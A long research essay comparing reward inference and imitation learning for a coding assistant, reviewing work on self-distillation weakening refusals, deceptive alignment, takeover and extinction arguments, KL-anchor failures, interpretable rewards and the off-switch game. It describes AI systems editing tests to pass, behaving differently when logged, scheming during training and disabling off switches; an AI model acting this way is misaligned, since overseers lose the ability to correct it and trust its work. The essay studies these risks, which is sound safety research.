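The method in the fourth row is the most useful comparison because it trains on the model's own outputs but has no separately fitted reward. The model writes its own reasoning, which earns a higher reward when it makes the expert's answer more probable. RARO beat this method by 8.2 points on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, and by far more on the puzzle and the poems. On the puzzle, however, the other method barely improved on the untrained model. Cai and colleagues suspect that the small model's reasoning was too poor for its probabilities to be informative.

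Iterative DPO uses no reward model. Over three rounds, it trains the model to favor the expert's answer over one of the model's own recent answers. It did no better than SFT on three of the four tests, and slightly worse on the poems. On those tests, training on fairly recent outputs was not enough to improve on SFT.

The comparison with SFT is less informative, because the SFT model learned only the experts' answers and had no practice in reasoning. On the puzzle, RARO solved 33.1% with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, less than SFT's 40.7%. RARO's score rose to 61.3% at 4,096 tokens, while SFT's didn't improve. RARO had learned to try a combination and start again when the result was too high.

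Cai and colleagues also weakened RARO in several ways while still training on the model's own outputs. On mathematics with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic had to decide without reasoning, and to 36.9% when it judged each answer alone instead of comparing two. Both results are close to SFT's 35.7%. The margins of error are about 2 points, so smaller differences are uncertain, but a poor critic seems to remove most of the benefit of training on the model's own outputs. Wiliński and colleagues also showed that the choice of reward matters when all runs train this way.

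RARO's results fit the generation–verification gap fairly well. Cai and colleagues chose the puzzle because checking a solution is easy, and the mathematics problems because checking one can be as hard as solving it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO beat SFT by 13.7 points on the puzzle and by 5.6 on mathematics. It came within 3.3 points of the answer checker on the puzzle and within 9.6 on mathematics. But two tasks that differ in many other ways can't establish the pattern.

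On-policy training and the reward may therefore contribute different things. Training a model on its own recent outputs helps it keep its earlier abilities, and a good reward affects how much it learns. Training the coding assistant on its own patches might preserve its refusal to write malware, but the assistant would not learn from this that editing a test is wrong.

### Whether earlier safety training survives

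Most of these studies measured forgetting on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Chen and colleagues also included two sets of safety prompts, because fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but they averaged the safety results with those from other tasks. After GRPO training on instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on five other tasks fell by an average of 0.2 points. A 10-point drop on one safety set and gains totaling 9 points on the other tasks would give the same average.

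*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) shows that refusals can degrade badly when the training prompts are themselves harmful requests. When the new task has nothing to do with safety, it is reasonable to expect refusals to survive in the same way as other abilities.

The experiment used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models initially answered safely or refused. The teacher was the current model with a short cue added to its prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to match the teacher without seeing the cue, then became the teacher for the next round. Before training, neither cue made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

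The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 questions. In the off-policy version, the student trained on the teacher's responses instead of its own.

| Training | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Off-policy, with the cue "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| On-policy, with the cue "Excellent" | 47–57% across the two models | 47–57% across the two models |

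On-policy training did less damage than off-policy training, but the damage was still substantial. It brought Qwen3 to 73% when the cue was "I like Owls". A third cue, "Do not help with my request", did not have this effect. The models could still do mathematics and follow instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

The effect also appeared when a simulated user, instructed to accept refusals, commented on each answer. The user praised the first refusals, but Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training.

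Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not make the models less safe. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts whose updates favoured unsafe answers, on-policy training on them raised compliance with harmful requests to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" reduced safety more in the larger models.

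Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a cue doubles the odds that it complies. With a fixed teacher, the student's rate rises to about 2%. But if each student becomes the next teacher and the cue keeps doubling the odds, the rate passes 50% after seven rounds.

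The experiment was designed to find failures, and the researchers reported results from the stage of training with the highest compliance on held-out questions, excluding models that had started to write nonsense. Their teacher also saw a cue instead of a demonstration. A demonstration of a refusal might protect the model, as the instruction not to help did. But the teacher also changes along with the student in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, so a small unwanted shift could build up in the same way.

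A fixed reward would not drift like this. If it gave instructions for building a weapon a low score in the first round, it would do the same in the tenth. This may make a separately fitted reward safer, but a policy can learn to exploit a reward that never changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not compare self-distillation with a fitted reward.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

To find out what each change contributes, the company could start from one model that reliably refuses to write malware and train copies of it on the same patches and refusals, with the same number of updates:

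1. SFT on the demonstrations.
2. The full loop, with a record of every response and its score.
3. Training a new copy on the recorded responses that scored highest. The reward and the responses are the same as in the second run, but the responses come from another model.
4. Self-distillation, which trains on the model's own responses without a fitted reward.

The second run should also learn only from high-scoring responses, so that it doesn't have an advantage over the third. Chen and colleagues tried something close to the third run, using a reward for correct answers. A model trained with SFT on responses from a reinforcement-learning run gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than the model trained in the original run.

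A fifth run could repeat the full loop with the scores shuffled among the responses. The model should learn nothing useful about what the engineers wanted, so any gain would have to come from something else. Robert and Qader report that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not of Llama or OLMo models. Many experiments in this field use Qwen, so the company should repeat the test with another model family.

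The evaluation should measure how often the assistant refuses malware requests, answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, and edits tests, and how it handles a kind of harmful request missing from the demonstrations. If self-distillation did as well as the full loop, the fitted reward would add little. If training on the recorded responses did as well, the company could get the benefit of the reward without on-policy training. If both fell short, the reward would probably be helping mainly by scoring the assistant's current mistakes.

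## The case that plain imitation is the safer method

Reward inference gets its advantages by training a model to score well on the inferred reward. Some alignment researchers think most of the danger comes from this training, and that plain imitation is therefore safer.

Their basic point is that SFT reinforces the engineers' patches, while training on a reward reinforces any high-scoring patch, whether or not an engineer would have written it. If the assistant happens to try a patch that alters the program reporting the test results, and the reward model scores it highly, the assistant will write more patches like it. An imitator may copy a bad patch or wrongly predict what an engineer would write, but its training never rewards it for finding a trick the engineers didn't use.

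### An argument about extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the risk that an AI system takes control of humanity and lets it die out. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. An AI system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably do neither. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims otherwise needs a very careful argument, and they respond to six attempts at one. Most of these describe a component inside the imitator that takes over the imitator's behaviour to pursue goals of its own.

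One argument that imitation could be dangerous, attributed to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a network may need a component that directs its attention in order to predict what an engineer will type. That component would have the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over all the world's resources, so a capable enough component would try to gain that control.

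Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which makes world domination much less useful. Their main reply is that the component's simplest belief about its own choices is that they affect only the current computation. This belief fits everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. A belief that the choices also affect the outside world would need extra detail about effects the component has never observed. The component could know a lot about the world, which helps in predicting people, without treating its own choices as a way to change the world.

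This reply works best for a network that only predicts a fixed set of texts. If a coding agent runs commands on a real machine and developers train it further on the results, its training data includes the effects of its outputs.

David Krueger objects that an imitator might do some reward inference of its own. "Fix the bug as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "fix the bug as this engineer would", so the imitator might adopt the simpler rule and pursue it by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and a rule under which people act like perfect optimizers in a few situations is more complicated than one under which they always act like people. No one has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. The coding assistant's data also supports this answer, since it comes from engineers who edit tests in a hurry and are clearly not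 perfect optimizers.

The best-known objection is deceptive alignment, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. Training might produce a network with a component that has its own goal and can detect that it is in training. The component would imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal after release.

Cohen and Hutter give two main reasons to doubt that a network trained to imitate people would contain a scheming component. First, predicting people doesn't require the component to believe that the world continues after the next parameter update, or that the future network is itself. Second, the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming component's only useful job would be to approve that part's output, which takes no computation. Training would therefore tend to repurpose the component's parameters.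 The component couldn't prevent this, because it has only one acceptable choice and so can't steer the updates.

They admit that the second reason is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The argument gets more complicated if the same parameters serve both parts. The first reason also seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how companies train and release them. But Hubinger and others claimed only that deception might arise, and their examples involved reinforcement learning, as Cohen and Hutter point out.

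### How current training differs

Together, these replies make it seem unlikely that an accurate imitator of people would cause extinction. Current language models differ from such an imitator in several ways.

Imitation may be inaccurate in rare situations, because the SFT loss is an average. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 gives the assistant a chance to delete a customer's database. An engineer would always ask first, but the assistant asks only half the time. This adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss on that prompt but only 0.00007 to the average, so training does very little to correct it. The situations that matter most for extinction are not in the data, because nobody has suddenly gained power over everyone else. Some people would surely use that power to rule, even if very few would want everyone dead. The argument that imitation is safe is therefore stronger for the risk of extinction than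 for the risk of a seizure of power.

The demonstrators are often not human either. In the experiments on cheating, the demonstrator was o4-mini, and a model that imitates it well will sometimes cheat too. We can't infer what such a demonstrator would do from the fact that few people would accept extinction.

The largest difference is that developers rarely stop at imitation. Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated after SFT, but some learned to cheat during later reinforcement learning, so the imitator's safety did not always carry over to the model trained from it.

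Cohen and Hutter's argument also does not rule out ordinary harms. People write malware and edit tests, and a perfect imitator would do both as often as they do.

The argument also does not count against every form of reward inference. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible. The coding assistant, which earns one score per patch, is very different from such an agent. They call imitation safe because it aims to make a model indistinguishable from people, and training against a continually refitted discriminator has the same aim. If people wrote the demonstrations, much of their case for imitation should apply to that method too, at least once training has succeeded. It does not apply to training on a frozen reward, which can push the model well beyond its demonstrators.

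### Whether developers can stop at imitation

A common reply is that imitation will not give developers all the abilities they want. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that an AI system could run an innovative company for years or invent a new field of science only by searching for actions that bring about some outcome or by copying people who know how. He expects a system that searches to be ruthless by default, because it will use any means that work. He agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they copy aren't. But he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can come only from search, and that developers will keep working until they have it.

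In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes explains why he expects imitation not to teach a model how to keep learning. A language-model network trained on the full record of a program learning an Atari game over a million steps might learn to play as the program did at any stage. But to keep improving as the program would, the network would have to reproduce the effect of many more changes to the program's weights while its own weights stayed fixed. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least when the subject is missing from its training data.

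Commenters on the post reply that a model can write notes and read them later, much as a person does. Byrnes answers that notes on advanced linear algebra are useless to a reader who has never seen a matrix, and that a model with fixed weights reads its notes from scratch at every token. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy the learning process too. In that case, the obstacle would be the networks developers use today rather than the goal of imitating people. His view that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation can also be challenged, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training.

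If Byrnes is right, imitation is less likely to be the last step, but it is no less safe. The company might still be able to stop at imitation, because it needs only reliable bug fixes, and imitators can sometimes do better than the people they learned from.

### Less reinforcement learning at the same level of ability

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that developers should accept weaker models. Training on human text puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability or plan ahead, and people can read the reasoning it writes. Rewarding correct final answers increases that pressure and reinforces any written reasoning that leads to a right answer, even if the text hides how the model got there. The post makes an exception for training that makes a model more helpful but not much more capable, as RLHF mostly does.

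Others compare models of equal ability and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the company wants an assistant that repairs 90% of bugs. A small model might manage this after reinforcement learning trains it to reason through each bug in writing. A model trained only to imitate finished patches might have to be much larger, and it would do most of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. If the danger depends mainly on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the larger imitator could be riskier.

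Supporters of imitation reply that the company shouldn't take the 90% for granted. When an ability is itself dangerous, a method that makes it harder to acquire has an advantage. This is a good argument about the most capable models, but it matters much less for a bug-fixing assistant.

The kind of reinforcement learning may also matter more than the amount. A model rewarded for software that sells well a year from now can pursue that result in almost any way, so it has far more freedom than a model graded on each line of a patch. The riskiest rewards are for results that a model can fake or strategies that people don't understand. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current models mainly to poor grading on tasks that are hard to check, and not to consistent hostile goals. This is informed opinion, not an experimental result, but it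 suggests that improving a bad reward could help as much as training on it less.

Inferred rewards are meant for tasks that are hard to check. Refitting them leaves the model much less freedom than freezing them does.

### Staying close to an imitator

Many developers compromise by optimizing a reward with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an imitator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the original policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. The probability of anything the imitator would never do stays at zero, and the probability of anything it would rarely do can grow only by a limited factor.

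This protection weakens as β, the strength of the penalty, decreases. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the imitator writes a certain destructive patch once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes it at most once in about 45,000 attempts, even if that patch scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At β = 0.05, the limit is about one attempt in three.

A commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025) makes a similar case without the formula. The commenter thinks that training models to pursue goals over long tasks will make them more like optimizers, but not enough to overcome the humanlike behaviour they start with.

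*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail. The imitator only approximates the demonstrators, so a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to them. Suppose the engineers never delete a database and the imitator does so 1 time in 1,000. The divergence from engineers to imitator, which SFT minimizes, is only 0.001. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, yet its divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. Even a policy that deletes the database every time has a divergence of only 6.9 from the imitator.

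Their main theorem is that such gaps are unavoidable for an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and pursues maximum reward from then on. Both fit the data equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the switch takes 30 more bits to describe, the second program gets at least 2⁻³⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one part in a billion. A policy that makes the switch then diverges from the imitator by at most about 21 in total, however long it pursues the reward.

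More demonstrations hardly help, because they only rule out switches triggered by events that have already happened. Simple new events keep occurring, so the safe amount of divergence grows extremely slowly. The theorem matters most if the highest-scoring behaviour is dangerous and simple to describe, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable agents. No real language model works like this ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment.

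The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as both teacher and student. Training rewarded the teacher for getting cheerful replies from the student, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Instead of the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, the experiment capped the teacher's total divergence at 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher also left out blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, because after those the original model also predicts more of them. With the cap at 10, the teacher sent empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original teacher 85% of the time when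 the cap was 10 and 89% when it was 20.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. In longer conversations with the same cap on total divergence, the simulated teacher was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the per-token average could therefore miss the problem.

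The experiment shows that a model can move a long way from humanlike behaviour under a fairly tight limit. Silence is a harmless failure, though, and the experiment didn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple. Similarly, Damani and colleagues' models learned to cheat on the tests under KL penalties of two strengths.

In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter questioned whether the anchor to human behaviour is weaker than the reward it restrains, arguing that a developer who can predict which results will deserve a high reward in a new situation can probably also predict what normal behaviour there looks like. Another replied that rewards generalize further than behaviour does, because people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have thought of some of the steps towards it. This is the main attraction of inferring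 a reward, and it is also why a tight anchor to human behaviour rules out unusual good solutions along with the bad ones.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. With three models of the company's engineers, it might work like this:

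| | Repair | Hide the fault | Edit the test | Ask for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 70% | 10% | 20% | – |
| Model B | 90% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Model C | 95% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Cautious anchor | 70% | 5% | 0% | 25% |

If one of the models is exactly right, the anchor never gives an action more probability than the real engineers do. A policy that stays close to the anchor is then at least as close to the engineers, and it can't do anything they would never do. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

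Nobody yet knows how to compute this anchor for a large language model. Training several imitators and using the lowest probability any of them assigns to each action might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the imitators might miss the same possibility. The guarantee also covers only actions the demonstrators never take. The company's engineers do sometimes edit tests, so even a perfect version of this anchor could let the assistant edit them too.

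## Whether an explicit reward can be inspected, corrected and kept uncertain

If the developer infers a reward from the engineers' patches, people can check whether that reward favours test edits, and correct it if so, before the assistant trains on it. The developer can also estimate how uncertain the reward is, and this uncertainty might give the assistant a reason to let people overrule it. Both advantages would matter even if reward inference and SFT produced equally good patches.

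### Rewards that people can read

A reward is easiest to inspect when it is a weighted sum of a few named features. Suppose the company scores each patch on whether it passes the tests, how many lines it changes and whether it touches a test file. After fitting, the weight for touching a test file is +0.8, because the engineers edited tests more often than the untrained assistant did. A reviewer can read that weight and change it to −5 without finding the bad patches.

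With SFT, the company could inspect the demonstrations, searching for patches that touch test files and then reading or deleting them. For a fault that people can describe in advance, this works about as well as changing a weight in the reward. The reward is more useful for slight tendencies across thousands of patches, which nobody would notice by reading the patches one at a time.

PARED comes close to the simple case, and reading its 44 weights exposed the length shortcut. A developer can see from the weights how much helpfulness counts, but not what the scoring language model rates as helpful. The choice of features can also hide a problem. If no feature records changes to test files, a weight that favours short patches may reward one-line test edits without anyone noticing.

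Refitting a reward makes it safer to optimize but harder to inspect, because once the model matches the demonstrations, the reward gives every output the same score. Wiliński and colleagues show that PARED's weights would ideally all be zero at that point, so a reviewer has to examine how the weights change during training instead.

A reward can also be a computer program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write Python functions that score expert behaviour above random behaviour. The model then revised functions using cases they had scored wrongly, and the search kept the best versions. On three of four simulated robots, agents trained on these functions did slightly better on average than agents trained with Ho and Ermon's method on 200 demonstrations, but on the fourth they did worse.

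A program could check that the coding assistant's patch passes the original tests and leaves the test files alone. A program that determines whether a refusal is justified is much harder to write. Sapora and colleagues tested their method on mazes, simulated robots and phone control, where a program can look up the state of the environment. They did not test it on written answers.

### Neural reward models

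Most rewards for language models are neural networks with billions of unlabelled weights, so people can test them but can't simply read them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced more than 100,000 scores per model. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. The researchers also found unduly low scores for terms such as "Black people" and "Jews", possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content.

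Some of these differences come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that learned from identical data but kept different values, depending on the language model they were built from. All these models learned from people's choices between responses, but a reward inferred from the engineers' patches could inherit preferences in the same way, even if no patch expressed them.

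A language model can also explain the scores in words. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by rewriting responses. If the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with concrete examples, adding examples to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an explainer trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may come from the rewriting, which can change more than the feature in question, but a developer who relied on these explanations would often be wrong.

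Even imperfect explanations can help correct a reward. He and colleagues collected explanations that seemed unrelated to quality, added the features they described to worse responses, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. This made the reward model less vulnerable to reward hacking in tests and mostly preserved its general accuracy.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, edit the reward more directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features, to write the reward score as a sum of each feature's contribution. They look for features that contribute unusually much to the scores of responses already known to exploit the reward. In one experiment, penalizing those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly,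 from 89.8% to 91.2%. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such features from the start.

The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so the company could use it against test edits, which it knows about, but not against an exploit that nobody has seen yet.

### What the trained model pursues

Reviewers can't tell what an assistant has learned from a reward just by reading the reward. Suppose they have read all of it and agree with it: it gives points for fixing a bug and takes them away for editing a test file. If a tool logs changes to test files in every training project, the assistant could learn never to edit tests, or it could learn not to edit them when a log would show it. Both habits earn the same reward in training, and the difference would appear only in a project without the log.

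Beigi and colleagues reconstruct a reward from a trained model's behaviour. They fit a reward that explains how the model's responses differ from those of the model it started from. In tests where they knew the reward used in training, the reconstruction disagreed with it on about one comparison in seven. Yet a new model trained on the reconstructed reward was hard to tell apart from the original, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses 48% of the time. Rewards that often disagree can produce very similar models, so behaviour is weak evidence about which reward a model would follow in new situations.

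### Why an unsure system might let people stop it

The other advantage comes from admitting that the inferred reward may be wrong. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies what he calls assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the reward from what the person does, and the person may act in ways that make it easier to learn. For example, an engineer might write an unusually simple patch to make the purpose clear.

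*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the assistant has a patch ready for a live payment system. It estimates a 0.6 probability that installing the patch is worth +10 to the company and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20.

- Installing the patch is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
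- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a reviewer who knows the right answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the reviewer allows the patch only when it is good.

An assistant that has the same goals as the company therefore does best by deferring. It has no reason to disable the off switch, because a reviewer who knows whether stopping is better for the company will use the switch only when it is. The argument depends on the reviewer's decision carrying that information. If a coin toss decided whether the patch went in, deferring would be worth −1, and the assistant should switch itself off instead.

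The benefit shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, and it also shrinks if the reviewer makes mistakes. The last column below assumes a reviewer who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the patch is good or bad:

| Probability that the patch is good | Install it | Switch off | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to a fallible reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
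| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

At 99%, the assistant does better by installing the patch than by asking the fallible reviewer. If each request lowered the payoff by 0.5, it would do better not to ask even a perfect reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that not deferring to a human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

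The worry is that an assistant could be certain of the wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell shows that if a machine's model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the machine can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Suppose the assistant considers only two possible rewards, one for passing tests and one for short patches. Enough evidence will make it confident in one of them, although neither penalizes losing customer data. It will then have no reason to ask before deleting that data.

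A developer can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt does more harm when the system has more actions to choose from. They also point out that their model treats the person as the only source of information about the reward. A system that could learn about the reward elsewhere might have reason to disable the off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

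Learning from demonstrations does leave plenty of honest doubt, since many rewards fit the same data equally well.

### Whether language-model methods keep the doubt

Most methods for language models fit a single reward and discard the alternatives. Keeping a range of rewards isn't enough by itself, because training can reduce the range to its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a system that can't learn more about its reward behaves as if it had only the average reward. In the example, the average value of installing the patch is −2, so a system trained on that average would switch off and miss the 6 points available from asking.

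*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps a range of possible rewards for each token, described by a mean and a standard deviation. The method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), can learn from demonstrations alone. Its training objective combines the SFT loss with a term that keeps the rewards close to a starting assumption and another that ties them to the model's estimates of how good each token is.

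In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AVA on demonstrations beat one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in 58% of comparisons on general instructions and lost in 35%. On mathematics, it won 47% and lost 43%. But when developers use AVA's reward to train a separate policy, the policy maximizes the expected reward and ignores how uncertain that reward is. Two patches with a mean reward of 1 count equally, even if the standard deviation is 0.1 for one and 5 for the other.

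Later work uses Bayesian reward inference in other ways. *X-KD* (2026) draws on it for distillation, where one language model learns from another. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use it to check what a model has learned. They compared responses from language models before and after the models were trained to avoid toxic text, and inferred a probability distribution over rewards. They split the data into five rounds, using the result of each round as the starting assumption for the next.

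When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward distribution identified the affected responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The average reward had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.70, and an ordinary toxicity classifier did little better than chance. The variance was also closely correlated with a response's distance from the training data. This is partly because the method's reward is a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty about the weights produces more variance when the features take unusual values. High variance is therefore a good sign that a response is unfamiliar, but a reward can have low variance and still be wrong.

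Bou and colleagues also trained models on the inferred reward, using only its average. With the reward from the first round of data, which was still poorly determined, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward.

Neither AVA nor *The Alignment Auditor* gives the trained model the option of asking a person, which the off-switch argument requires. A developer could add this option by keeping the reward model running after release and sending a patch to a reviewer whenever the variance is high. The software around the assistant would then decide when to defer, and this would work even if the assistant had learned nothing about when to ask.

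### Copying deference

SFT can also teach a model to defer. If the engineers asked a colleague before changing the payment system, the assistant learns to ask in similar cases. This habit doesn't depend on an estimate of the reward, so it won't disappear just because such an estimate becomes more certain.

But the engineers asked when they were unsure. Someone who had worked on the payment system for years may have changed it without asking, and an imitator can copy that confidence without the knowledge behind it. SFT also doesn't give developers a reason for asking that they could apply to new kinds of decisions, whereas a range of possible rewards lets them work out when asking is worth the trouble. Useful uncertainty doesn't always require a reward, though. The cautious anchor that Cohen and colleagues propose asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree about what the demonstrator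 would do.
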